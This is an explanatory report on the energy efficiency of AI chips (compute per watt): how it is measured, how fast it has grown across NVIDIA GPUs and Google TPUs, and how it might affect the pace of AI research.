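# Compute per watt in AI chips and its effect on the pace of AI research and capability

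## Compute per watt: what it measures and how it could affect AI progress

Compute per watt is the amount of arithmetic a computer does each second for every watt of electrical power it draws. Engineers use it to compare the energy efficiency of hardware from phone chips to supercomputers. It matters for AI because developers train and run models in large data centres, and a data centre's power supply is slow and costly to enlarge. If a new chip does twice the arithmetic on the same electricity, the same site can in principle provide twice the computing capacity. Its owner can then test more research ideas, train a larger model or serve more users.

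### Units

A joule is a unit of energy, and a watt is one joule per second. A 700-watt chip that runs for an hour therefore uses 2.52 million joules, or 0.7 kilowatt-hours. Arithmetic is usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Each is a single addition or multiplication of numbers in the computer's version of scientific notation. FLOP/s means floating-point operations per second. The common prefixes are tera (a trillion, 10¹²), peta (10¹⁵) and exa (10¹⁸).

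Dividing operations per second by joules per second cancels the seconds:

FLOP/s ÷ W = (FLOP/s) ÷ (J/s) = FLOP/J

Compute per watt is the number of operations a machine performs per joule. A chip rated at one teraFLOP/s per watt does a trillion operations per joule, so each operation uses a trillionth of a joule.

### Why one chip has many figures

NVIDIA's H100 is an accelerator, a chip built or adapted for neural-network arithmetic. It is a graphics processing unit (GPU), a type of chip that does many calculations in parallel. NVIDIA rates its power at up to 700 watts and lists a different peak speed for each number format, which is the way the chip stores a number in bits. Dividing those speeds by 700 watts gives the following range.

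| Number format | Peak rate (TFLOP/s) | Compute per watt (TFLOP/J) |
|---|---|---|
| FP64 (64 bits) | 34 | 0.05 |
| FP32 (32 bits) | 67 | 0.10 |
| TF32 (a shortened FP32), dense | 495 | 0.71 |
| BF16 (16 bits), dense | 990 | 1.41 |
| FP8 (8 bits), dense | 1,979 | 2.83 |
| FP8, sparse | 3,958 | 5.65 |

The highest figure is more than 100 times the lowest for the same chip. Part of the difference comes from using numbers with fewer bits, which need smaller circuits and less data movement. The jump between FP32 and TF32 comes largely from the chip's Tensor Cores, circuits that multiply blocks of numbers at once.

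The last row depends on sparsity. Software sets two of every four weights in a block to zero, the chip skips the multiplications by zero, and the published rate counts the skipped operations as though the chip had done them. NVIDIA's specification gives the Tensor Core rates in this form. According to Tübingen ML Cloud's documentation page *H100*, the dense rates are half as high. That ratio does not hold for every chip. For the newer GB300, Lockwood lists 15,000 TFLOP/s dense and 20,000 sparse in the 4-bit format FP4. Comparing one chip's sparse rate with another's dense rate can therefore show a doubling even when the hardware has not improved.

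Power is also uncertain, because a chip's actual draw varies with the work. Its rated power, or thermal design power (TDP), is the power its designers expect it to dissipate under load. *MLPerf Power* (Tschand, Rajan and colleagues, 2024) added electricity measurements to MLPerf, an industry benchmark in which companies run the same AI tasks on their own machines, and collected 1,841 measurements from 60 systems. Ordinary power meters are impractical for training clusters of more than 10,000 GPUs, so the method combines the hardware's own power counters with estimates for the network switches. The measurements include an air-cooled server's fans but not the building equipment that provides much of a liquid-cooled server's cooling, which makes liquid-cooled machines look somewhat more efficient than they are.

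Chips also rarely work at their peak rate, because their arithmetic units wait for data from memory or for results from other chips. Utilisation is the share of the peak rate that a real workload achieves. *Sustainable AI Training via Hardware–Software Co-Design* (Makin and Maliakkal, 2025) cites average GPU use of 30–50% in data centres. This second-hand figure is only a rough guide to utilisation, since how busy a chip is is not quite the same as its share of peak arithmetic. Stalled chips still draw power, so stalls reduce the useful work done per joule. Software can recover some of this loss. Tschand and colleagues compared submissions on similar hardware and found software changes that improved energy efficiency by up to 28% while reducing speed by less than 1%.

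Compute per watt also depends on how much of the building's power is counted. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the power entering a data centre divided by the power that reaches its computing equipment. At a PUE of 1.4, each watt of computing adds 0.4 watts for cooling, lighting and electrical losses. Operators usually average PUE over a year. In *GPUs account for about 40% of power usage in AI data centers* (2025), Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing, instead estimated PUE at peak load. It arrived at 1.4 by averaging 1.44 for large data centres and 1.35 for AI sites.

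PUE leaves out the overheads inside the computing equipment. Epoch AI calculated that servers built around NVIDIA's GB200 chips need 1.53 watts in total for each watt of GPU power, and that network switches and management machines multiply this by 1.14. With a PUE of 1.4, the full overhead is 1.53 × 1.14 × 1.4 = 2.44, so the GPUs receive about 41% of the site's power. These numbers are based mainly on reference designs, and real sites differ, partly because some types of chiller use up to twice as much energy as others. Epoch AI used a similar multiplier, 2.5, to estimate that all the AI chips sold as of 2025 would need about 30 gigawatts. An overhead of 2.44 reduces the H100's 1.41 TFLOP per joule in dense BF16 to 0.58 for the whole site.

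### How shrinking transistors improved efficiency

For several decades, chipmakers gained efficiency almost automatically by making transistors smaller. In 1965 Gordon Moore observed that the number of components on the most economical chip was doubling every year, and in 1975 he revised the period to two years. This trend, known as Moore's law, describes the number of components, not their power use. Robert Dennard made the connection to power in 1974, when he showed how shrinking a chip's voltages along with its dimensions would affect the power it used.

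The energy to switch a transistor is proportional to its capacitance (the charge it stores per volt) times the square of the voltage. Suppose engineers shrink every dimension and every voltage by a factor *k*. Capacitance falls by *k* and voltage squared by *k*², so each switch takes *k*³ times less energy. The same area now holds *k*² times as many transistors, and each can switch *k* times as often. Power per unit of area changes by

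*k*² × *k* ÷ *k*³ = 1

and so stays constant. With *k* = 1.4, a chip of the same size and power does about 2.7 times as much switching per second. This is Dennard scaling.

The industry followed the rule only loosely. *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* (Horowitz, Alon and colleagues, 2005) recounts that chipmakers held the supply voltage at 5 volts until the mid-1990s, then lowered it in step with transistor size. They also roughly doubled clock speeds with each generation, faster than smaller transistors alone would have allowed, and power density rose 30-fold. From the 130-nanometre generation of the early 2000s onward, the voltage hardly fell.

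The obstacle was leakage, the current that flows through a transistor even when it is off. A transistor turns on when the voltage at its gate passes a threshold, and leakage grows exponentially as that threshold falls, at a rate that depends on temperature and not on the transistor's size. Designers therefore had to stop lowering the threshold. With the threshold fixed, a lower supply voltage makes the transistor slower. If the supply voltage stays constant, shrinking transistors by a factor of *k* cuts the energy per switch by only *k* instead of *k*³, and a chip filled with the smaller transistors runs hotter even at the same clock speed. By the mid-2000s, power had become the main constraint on chip design.

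Further gains increasingly had to come from how engineers arranged the transistors. AI accelerators rely on two methods that Horowitz and colleagues pointed to. Specialised hardware avoids much of the overhead of a general-purpose processor, and parallelism saves power because two units at half speed use less than one at full speed.

*Implications of Historical Trends in the Electrical Efficiency of Computing* (Koomey, Berard and colleagues, 2011) measured efficiency as the number of computations a machine could do in an hour at full load, divided by the kilowatt-hours it used in that hour. Efficiency doubled every 1.57 years between 1946 and 2009, a trend now known as Koomey's law. The trend began before the microchip, with efficiency doubling every 1.35 years in the vacuum-tube period. In 2016, Koomey's *Our latest on energy efficiency of computing over time* reported that a re-analysis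 of the same data gave a doubling time of 2.6 years after 2000, and attributed the slowdown to the end of Dennard scaling. Over a decade, efficiency would grow about 83-fold at the old rate and 14-fold at the new one.

Supercomputers have done slightly better than that slower rate. Prieto, Prieto and Escobar (2024), in *Evolution of Computing Energy Efficiency*, found that the efficiency of the best supercomputers doubled every 2.29 years from 2008 to 2023. *Analysis of the carbon footprint of HPC* (2025) reports a rise from 4.5 billion FLOP/s per watt in late 2013 to 65.39 billion in 2023, which works out to a doubling about every two and a half years, and attributes part of the progress after 2019 to GPUs. Supercomputer rankings use 64-bit arithmetic, so they don't capture AI chips' gains from shorter number formats. For AI hardware, Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts the improvement at roughly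 40% a year, a doubling about every two years.

### From power to operations

Four quantities determine how much arithmetic a data centre does:

**operations done = power × compute per watt × utilisation × time**

Power is in watts, compute per watt is in FLOP per joule, time is in seconds, and utilisation is a unitless fraction. If power means the whole site's supply, compute per watt must also account for its overheads.

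A site with a 100-megawatt supply could power about 58,500 H100s if each chip draws its rated 700 watts and the site uses 2.44 watts for every watt that reaches a GPU. About 41 megawatts would then reach the GPUs. Epoch AI derived the 2.44 figure for a later chip rather than the H100. This example also assumes that the site draws all 100 megawatts for 30 days without interruption, and that the chips do dense BF16 arithmetic at 40% utilisation, the middle of Makin and Maliakkal's range.

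For comparison, NVIDIA publishes a specification for a 100-megawatt site with 40,000 of its newer Rubin GPUs. The second column below assumes that the 100 megawatts cover the whole site, including cooling, and that the published rates are for dense computation.

| | H100 site | Rubin site |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 100 MW | 100 MW |
| Peak BF16 rate | 58 EFLOP/s | 160 EFLOP/s |
| Compute per watt, whole site | 0.58 TFLOP/J | 1.6 TFLOP/J |
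| Utilisation | 40% | 40% |
| Time | 2.592 million s | 2.592 million s |
| Operations done | 6.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP |

With the other three quantities equal, the newer chips do about 2.8 times as much arithmetic in the month, but the results are sensitive to the assumptions. If NVIDIA's 100 megawatts cover only the computing equipment, a PUE of 1.4 reduces the advantage to about 2.0. If the Rubin site switches to FP8, its total rises to 7.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than four times its BF16 figure on the same hardware. Output is proportional to utilisation, so either site loses a quarter of its output at 30% utilisation instead of 40%.

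Epoch AI reports that, as of 2025, the power needed to train the most advanced models was doubling every year. Combined with a 40% annual gain in efficiency, that would raise the compute of a training run 2.8-fold a year (2 × 1.4) if utilisation and the length of the run stayed the same. Extra power would account for about two-thirds of that growth on a logarithmic scale.

### Three uses of compute

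AI companies spend compute on experiments, final training and inference. Experiments test ideas such as a new model design, a different mix of data or a change to the training method, often on a model much smaller than the one the company hopes to release. Final training produces the released model. Inference is running a trained model to produce output for customers or the company's own staff.

Uses of compute can overlap. In reinforcement learning, for example, a model generates answers and then learns from their scores, so the chips perform inference during training. Classifying compute by its purpose avoids this problem, because such a run then counts as training or as an experiment.

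Much of a company's hardware can do all three jobs, so using it for one leaves less for the others. A month of computing at the H100 site could go into one training run of 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 600 experiments of 10²³ FLOP each, or answering users' questions. The size of a fleet therefore doesn't determine by itself how much research it supports.

### How better chips could lead to more capable AI

Better chips could speed up AI progress by giving a company more compute, which allows more or faster experiments, which in turn lead to more capable systems. Any of these steps can fail or have only a weak effect.

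More efficient chips enlarge a fleet most directly when electricity is the scarce resource. If a company is short of money or cannot buy enough chips, saving power helps it less. Older chips also stay in service for years, so a fleet's average efficiency lags behind that of the newest model. Still, computer buyers have long taken efficiency gains as extra speed. Koomey and colleagues found that the performance of personal computers and their computations per kilowatt-hour both doubled about every 1.5 years, so the power each machine used at full load changed little.

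Extra compute helps research only if the company does not use it to serve customers. In the MLPerf training results for Llama 2 70B, a language model from Meta, Tschand and colleagues found that using 64 times as many accelerators cut the training time by 93% but raised the energy for the job 3.8-fold. A laboratory with a fixed power supply can therefore finish each experiment sooner this way, but it will run fewer experiments in total. More chips also do little to shorten the time researchers take to choose an experiment, write the code or interpret the result.

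Experiments can raise capability by leading to better algorithms. A successful experiment may increase algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability, so that the same chips can train a more capable model. How much extra experiments contribute depends on whether good ideas become harder to find and whether compute can substitute for researchers' labour. Better chips can also raise capability without new discoveries, because a company can use the added compute for a larger final training run or let the finished model do more computation on each question.

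## Epoch AI's chip records: how fast efficiency has grown and whether the growth has sped up

Epoch AI keeps a public dataset of more than 180 AI accelerators. It covers chips used to train a notable model, chips that large cloud companies rent out for machine learning, and chips clearly designed for that work. The specifications come mainly from manufacturers' datasheets. Several research groups have used these or similar records to estimate how fast compute per watt is growing, and their estimates range from 26% to 72% a year.

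### Published growth rates

Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) gives the lowest rate. Epoch AI divided peak FP32 speed by rated power for 43 chips common in machine-learning experiments between 2010 and 2023. Efficiency doubled every 3.0 years, a growth rate of 26% a year. When Epoch AI refitted the trend to 1,000 random resamples of the data, 90% of the doubling times fell between 2.7 and 3.3 years. GPUs in general started out less efficient but improved slightly faster, and their efficiency doubled every 2.7 years.

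A year later, Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) used a different number format, comparing leading GPUs and TPUs (tensor processing units, Google's own AI chips) by their 16-bit speed on Tensor Cores or similar circuits. The most efficient chip at the time was Meta's MTIA, at up to 2.1 TFLOP per joule, compared with 1.4 for the H100. But Epoch AI lists the MTIA's two versions at only 51 and 180 TFLOP/s and the H100 at 990, so a laboratory would not always choose the most efficient chip for a large training run.

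*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) measured the efficiency of 57 whole machines that ranked among the world's ten fastest AI supercomputers when they started up, between 2019 and early 2025. Efficiency here is peak 16-bit speed divided by the power the machine's data centre needs, including cooling. It grew 1.34× a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.25 to 1.43. Where an owner had not reported the power, the team estimated it from the number and type of chips. They assumed that chips always take the same share of the computing equipment's power, so these estimates miss any savings in network switches or host processors. Better cooling and power conversion added less than 5% a year, and nearly all the rest came from new chips.

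Two papers from 2026 give higher rates. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *To Store or To Regenerate?*, wanted to know when it becomes cheaper to generate an AI image again than to store it, and needed a trend in computing energy for the calculation. Using data-centre chips from Epoch AI's dataset, they found that the energy for a trillion operations fell about 31% a year in 16-bit arithmetic. It fell about 42% a year when they counted each chip at the lowest precision it supports. The equivalent growth in operations per joule is larger than those percentages:

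1 ÷ (1 − 0.31) = 1.45

1 ÷ (1 − 0.42) = 1.72

*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) covers 102 NVIDIA data-centre GPUs released between 2007 and 2025. Among the fastest models of each year, 16-bit speed grew 68.7% a year and rated power grew 8.6%, so speed per watt grew 55.4% a year.

| Chips or machines | Years | Number format | Power counted | Growth per year | Doubling time |
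|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 43 machine-learning chips | 2010–2023 | FP32 | Chip | 1.26× | 3.0 years |
| Leading GPUs and TPUs | To 2024 | 16-bit | Chip | 1.40× | 2.1 years |
| Ten fastest AI supercomputers | 2019–2025 | 16-bit | Whole site | 1.34× | 2.4 years |
| Data-centre accelerators | 2016–2024 | 16-bit | Chip | 1.45× | 1.9 years |
| Data-centre accelerators | 2016–2024 | Lowest available | Chip | 1.72× | 1.3 years |
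| Fastest NVIDIA GPUs | 2007–2025 | FP32, then 16-bit | Chip | 1.55× | 1.6 years |

### Why the rates differ

Estimates of efficiency growth rose from 26% in work published in 2023 to 45% or more in work published in 2026, mostly because the methods differed.

The choice of number format affects the measured trend most. An FP32 rating leaves out the Tensor Cores, which perform most AI computation. Epoch AI found that switching from FP32 to 16-bit arithmetic on Tensor Cores makes a chip about eight times faster on average, and about 15 times faster for the H100. A trend measured in FP32 throughout excludes this gain, while one that starts in FP32 and ends in 16-bit Tensor Core arithmetic counts it as growth.

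Del Sozzo and colleagues' trend is of the second type. NVIDIA's GPUs had no 16-bit hardware before 2016, so the team used FP32 speeds for the older models and Tensor Core speeds from 2017 onward. Over 18 years, an eightfold step adds about 12% a year to growth measured between the first and last points, but about 19% a year to a fitted line, because a step near the middle of the period tilts the line most. The 19% alone would lift Epoch AI's 26% to roughly 50%. The team's choice is reasonable for describing the past, since a buyer in 2015 could do no better than FP32, but it is a poor basis for a forecast because NVIDIA can introduce Tensor Cores only once.

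The estimated growth rate also depends on which chips are included. Del Sozzo and colleagues argue that Epoch AI's broader sample gives too much weight to devices that few AI developers use. They find that 16-bit speed (not speed per watt) grew 62% a year across all of NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs, compared with Epoch AI's 36%.

The supercomputer trend starts in 2019, after the step had already happened. Pilz and colleagues report that NVIDIA's V100, the first GPU with Tensor Cores, supplied more than 90% of installed performance in their dataset between 2019 and 2021. The confidence interval for their trend contains both of Epoch AI's rates, 1.26× and 1.40×, so the three earliest estimates are compatible with a single growth rate.

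All six rates use peak speeds and rated or estimated power. NVIDIA calculates its peak speeds at a boost clock that a chip can hold only briefly before it exceeds its rated power and slows down. This doesn't affect the growth rates if every generation falls short of its peak speed by the same proportion, but if newer chips slow down more, the published rates are too high.

### Efficiency chip by chip

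The next table gives peak dense rates for individual GPUs. The P100, A100 and B200 rows are based on Zheng and colleagues, who put the energy per trillion operations at 14.14, 1.28 and 0.44 joules.

| Chip | Year | 16-bit rate (TFLOP/s) | Rated power (W) | 16-bit TFLOP/J | TFLOP/J in the lowest floating-point format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA P100 | 2016 | 21 | 300 | 0.07 | 0.07 (FP16) |
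| NVIDIA A100 | 2020 | 312 | 400 | 0.78 | 0.78 (FP16) |
| NVIDIA H100 | 2022 | 990 | 700 | 1.41 | 2.83 (FP8) |
| NVIDIA B200 | 2024 | 2,250 | 1,000 | 2.25 | 9.0 (FP4) |
| NVIDIA B300 | 2025 | 2,250 | 1,100 | 2.05 | 12.7 (FP4) |
| AMD MI355X | 2025 | 2,520 | 1,400 | 1.8 | – |

The B200's FP4 figure assumes that speed doubles each time the number of bits halves, which Del Sozzo and colleagues describe as the usual pattern. The B300 is an exception, with an FP4 speed 3.1 times its FP8 speed. The AMD row also comes from their paper, in which the MI355X has 1.27 times the B300's rated power and 1.12 times its 16-bit speed.

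In 16-bit arithmetic, NVIDIA's 2025 chip, the B300, is about 9% less efficient than the B200. Epoch AI lists a higher speed for the B300, 2,500 TFLOP/s, which would make the two chips equally efficient. With either figure, the B300 is no more efficient than the B200 at 16-bit, and all its improvement came in FP4.

Much of the increase in speed per chip came from extra power. The B200 is about seven times as fast as the A100 at 16 bits, but its rated power is 2.5 times as high. The same was true of supercomputers. Pilz and colleagues found that speed per chip grew 1.6× a year while efficiency grew 1.34×, so power per chip must have risen by about 1.2× a year.

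*Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) reports the efficiency of complete TPU supercomputers relative to the TPU v2. The figures are again based on peak speed and rated power.

| TPU | Year | 16-bit speed per watt | Speed per watt in the fastest format |
|---|---|---|---|
| v2 | 2017 | 1 | 1 |
| v3 | 2018 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| v4 | 2021 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
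| v5p | 2023 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Ironwood | 2025 | 14.7 | 29.3 |

Ironwood is the first of these chips to run faster in an 8-bit format than in a 16-bit one, so only its row has two different values. Over the eight years, efficiency grew 1.40× a year at 16 bits and 1.53× a year in each chip's fastest format. The 16-bit rate is the same as Epoch AI's rate for leading chips.

Epoch AI also lists 16-bit speeds for Amazon's Trainium2 (670 TFLOP/s) and Google's TPU v6e (920 TFLOP/s), but without power ratings, so their efficiency cannot be calculated from these entries.

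### Has growth accelerated?

Each of the two tables covers two four-year periods, so we can compare them directly to see whether growth has sped up. With the number format held fixed at 16 bits, growth in NVIDIA's efficiency slowed sharply. Efficiency rose 11-fold between 2016 and 2020, or 1.82× a year, and 2.9-fold between 2020 and 2024, or 1.31× a year.

| | First four years | Next four years |
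|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA (from 2016), 16-bit | 1.82× a year | 1.31× a year |
| NVIDIA (from 2016), lowest floating-point format | 1.82× a year | 1.84× a year |
| Google (from 2017), 16-bit | 1.49× a year | 1.31× a year |
| Google (from 2017), fastest format | 1.49× a year | 1.56× a year |

NVIDIA's first period includes the introduction of Tensor Cores, which raised peak 16-bit speed from 21 to about 120 TFLOP/s in one generation. The 1.82× rate is therefore a poor guide to the normal pace of improvement. Google's chips already had matrix circuits in 2017, and their 16-bit growth slowed much less. Both companies' rates were 1.31× a year in the second period. If NVIDIA's second period runs to the B300 instead of the B200, its 16-bit rate drops to about 1.2× a year.

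Allowing the number format to shrink removes the slowdown. NVIDIA's growth stays almost constant and Google's rises slightly, but with so few chips that increase is too small to count as acceleration. The NVIDIA result depends on leaving out integer arithmetic. The A100 could multiply 8-bit integers at twice its 16-bit rate, and counting that mode changes NVIDIA's two growth rates to about 2.2× and 1.5×.

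Narrower number formats cannot provide this boost for long. Going from 16 bits to 4 made NVIDIA's chips four times as fast between 2020 and 2024, or 1.41× a year, which was more than all other improvements combined. Only two halvings remain between 4 bits and 1. Since each halving usually doubles speed, they would bring at most another factor of four. Del Sozzo and colleagues make this objection to "Huang's law", named after NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang. In a 2024 version of the law, NVIDIA reported a 1,000-fold gain in AI computing over eight years by comparing the P100 in FP16 with the B200 in sparse FP4. In dense 16-bit arithmetic, the B200 is about 107 times as fast as the P100, and about 32 times as fast per watt.

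The choice of years also affects the result, because efficiency jumps when a new generation arrives and changes little in between. Google's 16-bit efficiency rose only 6% between 2021 and 2023 and then nearly tripled by 2025. Performance per dollar is also uneven. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts its growth at 49% a year since 2023, but most of that came after mid-2024, when buyers moved to the B200's generation. Someone who measured only the past two years could easily mistake a single generation's jump for a faster trend.

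Efficiency can also be measured by the operations chips actually perform, rather than their peak arithmetic. Jouppi and colleagues report the carbon emissions from the electricity Google's chips use per operation performed. Excluding credit for clean energy purchases, these fell from 793 grams per 10¹⁸ operations on the TPU v4 to 195 grams on Ironwood. If both chips ran on electricity with the same emissions per kilowatt-hour, operations performed per joule rose 4.1-fold in four years, or 1.42× a year. This rate is between the 16-bit and fastest-format rates for the same period, which is consistent with Google's workloads mixing formats, although changes in utilisation could have the same effect. The series begins with the TPU v4, so it cannot show whether the pace has changed.

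Efficiency grows much faster when measured in answers or solved tasks per watt, because that measure also includes improvements in the models. In *intelligence per watt*, a post on an investor's blog, Tunguz reports that the useful output per watt of AI models running on local machines rose 5.3-fold between 2023 and 2025. Better models contributed a factor of 3.1 and better chips a factor of 1.7. The improvement from chips is about 1.3× a year, close to the recent 16-bit rate in data centres, though this is weak evidence about large accelerators.

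AMD expects faster gains. DataCenterNews reports a company scenario in which AI systems deliver 20 times as much compute per watt in 2030 as in 2024. That would require growth of 1.65× a year, whereas 1.31× a year would give a fivefold gain. The scenario covers whole systems on a training workload and relies on the projected performance of future products.

### Comparison with general-purpose computers

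The efficiency of AI chips has not clearly grown faster than that of earlier computers. Koomey and colleagues found that computing efficiency doubled every 1.57 years from 1946 to 2009, or 56% growth a year. The later figure for the period after 2000 is a doubling every 2.6 years, or 31% a year. In Del Sozzo and colleagues' trend for NVIDIA's fastest GPUs, efficiency also doubles every 1.57 years. The match is a coincidence, because Koomey's series measures full-load computations on general-purpose machines, while Del Sozzo's combines peak rates in two number formats. Still, it suggests that specialised circuits and shorter number formats returned AI chips to roughly the pace that ordinary computers kept while Dennard scaling lasted.

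With the format fixed at 16 bits, efficiency doubled every 2.6 years from NVIDIA's A100 to its B200, the same rate as for general-purpose computers after 2000. Scientific supercomputers improved about as fast without switching to shorter number formats. Pilz and colleagues calculate that the efficiency of the best machines grew by a factor of 1.31 a year between 2013 and 2023. *Analysis of the carbon footprint of HPC*, the source of their data, notes that the latest rankings showed little further improvement.

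### Slower growth in memory bandwidth

Memory bandwidth is the amount of data a chip can read from its main memory each second. Epoch AI found that bandwidth doubled about every four years between 2010 and 2023, while FP32 speed doubled every 2.3 years. Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that bandwidth per watt grew 19.4% a year for NVIDIA's fastest GPUs, while arithmetic speed per watt grew 55.4% a year. Over ten years, those rates compound to increases of about 6-fold and 82-fold.

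Google's figures show a similar gap. Bandwidth per chip rose from 700 to 7,300 gigabytes per second between the TPU v2 and Ironwood, and rated power per chip rose about 3.4-fold. Bandwidth per watt therefore roughly tripled in eight years, while 16-bit arithmetic per watt grew nearly 15-fold.

A chip reaches its peak speed only if it uses each number it fetches from memory many times. To keep the arithmetic units busy, each 16-bit number had to take part in about 130 operations on the TPU v2, and must take part in about 630 on Ironwood. The requirement is the same for Ironwood's 8-bit format, because halving the size of a number doubles both how many numbers arrive each second and how many operations the chip can do on them in that time.

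Training can often meet this requirement, since it multiplies large blocks of numbers and reuses each number many times. Generating text for a single user involves much less reuse, because the chip must reread the model's parameters for every word or word fragment. Output per watt here follows memory bandwidth more closely than peak arithmetic. At 19.4% a year, output per watt would grow about sixfold in a decade with the number format unchanged. Storing the model in half as many bits could roughly double it again.

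## Google's TPUs: what a chip saves by doing only neural-network arithmetic

Google designed its TPUs around one task, multiplying the large matrices of numbers that make up a neural network. A conventional processor uses most of its energy to move data and manage instructions, and a chip built for a single task can avoid much of that work.

### The energy cost of moving data

In *Computing's Energy Problem (and what we can do about it)*, Horowitz (2014) estimated how much energy individual operations use on a chip made with a 45-nanometre process. A picojoule (pJ) is a trillionth of a joule.

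| Operation | Energy (pJ) |
|---|---|
| Add two 8-bit integers | 0.03 |
| Multiply two 8-bit integers | 0.2 |
| Multiply two 32-bit integers | 3.1 |
| Multiply two 32-bit floating-point numbers | 3.7 |
| Read from on-chip cache | 10–100 |
| Read 64 bits from off-chip memory | 1,300–2,600 |

A 64-bit read from off-chip memory delivers two 32-bit numbers. If a processor fetched both to multiply them once, the fetch would use 350 to 700 times as much energy as the multiplication.

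Instructions also use a lot of energy. A general-purpose processor has to fetch and decode each one, read its inputs from registers and write back the result. According to lecture notes from the University of Pennsylvania, a processor instruction uses about 100 times as much energy as the arithmetic it performs. A matrix chip can spread this energy over a huge number of operations. On the first TPU, one 12-byte instruction could start 13 million multiplications for a batch of 200 inputs.

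Smaller transistors have reduced the energy needed for arithmetic but not for memory access. Lee and Bruck (2026), in *Data Gravity and the Energy Limits of Computation*, cite Google's figures for a 7-nanometre process, in which a 32-bit floating-point multiplication takes 1.31 pJ but a 64-bit read from ordinary memory still takes about 1,300 pJ. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), made of stacked memory chips beside the processor, reduces the read to 250–450 pJ, which is still roughly 190 to 340 times the energy of the multiplication.

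### How a systolic array reuses numbers

The main component of every TPU is a systolic array, a grid of simple cells that work in step. Each cell holds one of the network's weights (its learned parameters). On every clock tick, the cell multiplies its weight by an input arriving from the left and adds the product to a running total arriving from above. It then passes the input to the right and the new total down. The chip reads each input from memory once, and every cell in a row uses it.

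Suppose the chip has to multiply these two matrices:

[1 2; 3 4] × [5 6; 7 8] = [19 22; 43 50]

Semicolons separate the rows. The array has four cells, with weights 5 and 6 in the top row and 7 and 8 in the bottom row. Inputs 1 and then 3 enter the top row, and 2 and then 4 enter the bottom row, starting one tick later.

| Tick | Cell with 5 | Cell with 6 | Cell with 7 | Cell with 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
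| 1 | 1 × 5 = 5 | – | – | – |
| 2 | 3 × 5 = 15 | 1 × 6 = 6 | 5 + 2 × 7 = **19** | – |
| 3 | – | 3 × 6 = 18 | 15 + 4 × 7 = **43** | 6 + 2 × 8 = **22** |
| 4 | – | – | – | 18 + 4 × 8 = **50** |

The calculation takes eight multiplications. A chip that fetched both numbers for each one would make 16 reads. The array makes only eight reads, four for the weights and four for the inputs. Both write four results, provided that the first chip keeps its running totals in registers.

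For two *n* × *n* matrices, the number of reads falls from 2*n*³ to 2*n*², because each number is read once and used *n* times. The first TPU had an array of 256 × 256 cells, and multiplying two matrices of that size takes 131,072 reads instead of 33.6 million.

By a rough estimate from Horowitz's figures, fetching two 32-bit operands from off-chip memory and multiplying them takes at least 1,300 + 3.7 ≈ 1,304 pJ. If each operand is used in 256 multiplications after being fetched, the energy per multiplication falls to 1,300 ÷ 256 + 3.7 ≈ 8.8 pJ, about 150 times less. This overstates the array's advantage over a real processor, which also keeps recently used data in its caches, and it leaves out the energy the array uses to pass numbers between cells.

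The saving also depends on having enough inputs for each set of weights. To run at full speed, the first TPU had to do about 1,350 multiply-and-add steps for every byte of weights it read from off-chip memory. Google's most heavily used network did only 200 and reached 13% of the chip's peak speed. Larger arrays can also be slower, because a matrix that does not fit evenly leaves cells idle. Google estimated that a 600 × 600 matrix would take 18 microseconds on a 256 × 256 array and 32 on a 512 × 512 array.

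A later comparison gives some evidence of how much reuse helps in practice. Jouppi, Kurian and colleagues (2023), in *TPU v4*, measured the power of 64-chip systems running MLPerf training tasks. NVIDIA's A100 drew 380 watts per chip on the language model BERT and 273 on the image model ResNet, compared with 197 and 206 for the TPU v4. In systems of similar size, the TPU was also 1.15 times as fast on BERT and 1.67 times as fast on ResNet, so it did about 2.2 times as much work per joule on both tasks. Both chips date from 2020 and use a 7-nanometre process, and the A100 has the higher peak speed.

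The TPU's 128 × 128 arrays use each input 128 times, whereas the A100's 4 × 4 multipliers use it four times. But the TPU also has four times as much on-chip memory, while the A100 is about 40% bigger and has a register file about 100 times as large. The Google team could not say how much each difference affected power use.

### The first TPU

Google began the TPU project after a 2013 projection that three minutes of voice search per user per day would force it to double its data centres' computing capacity. Its engineers took 15 months to design, build and deploy the chip, which entered service in 2015. It could run trained networks but not train them, and it worked mainly in 8-bit integers. Control circuits took up 2% of the chip, which had no caches and none of the circuits that general-purpose processors use to predict and reorder their work.

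Jouppi, Young and colleagues (2017), in *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit*, compared the TPU with an Intel Haswell CPU and an NVIDIA K80 GPU from the same data centres, using six neural networks that represented 95% of Google's inference demand. Weighted by how often Google ran each type of network, one TPU did as much work as 29.2 Haswell chips.

The advantage per watt depends on how the host server is counted. A server with two Haswell chips was rated at 504 watts, and adding four TPUs raised the rating to 861. Relative to the plain server, the work done per watt was

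(4 × 29.2 ÷ 861) ÷ (2 ÷ 504) = 34

Subtracting the host's 504 watts from the TPU server leaves 357 watts for the TPUs and raises the ratio to about 83. In the table below, the lower end of each range weights all six networks equally, and the upper end weights them by Google's actual mix.

| TPU performance per watt | Relative to CPU | Relative to GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Host server's power included | 17–34× | 14–16× |
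| Host server's power excluded | 41–83× | 25–29× |

Google's often-quoted figures of 30 times the performance per watt of GPUs and 80 times that of CPUs come from the upper ends of the ranges in the second row. For a data centre with a fixed power supply, the first row is the better guide because it includes the power used by the host servers, which the TPUs need to run.

Lower-precision arithmetic and response-time limits contributed to the gap, as did the TPU's specialised circuits. An 8-bit integer multiplication can take a sixth of the energy of a 16-bit floating-point one, and the K80 had no fast 8-bit mode. Google's services also had to answer quickly. On one network with a limit of 7 milliseconds, the K80 could use only 37% of its maximum throughput, compared with 80% for the TPU. However, the TPU used 88% of its full power at a tenth of its full load, so it lost much of its advantage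 when lightly used.

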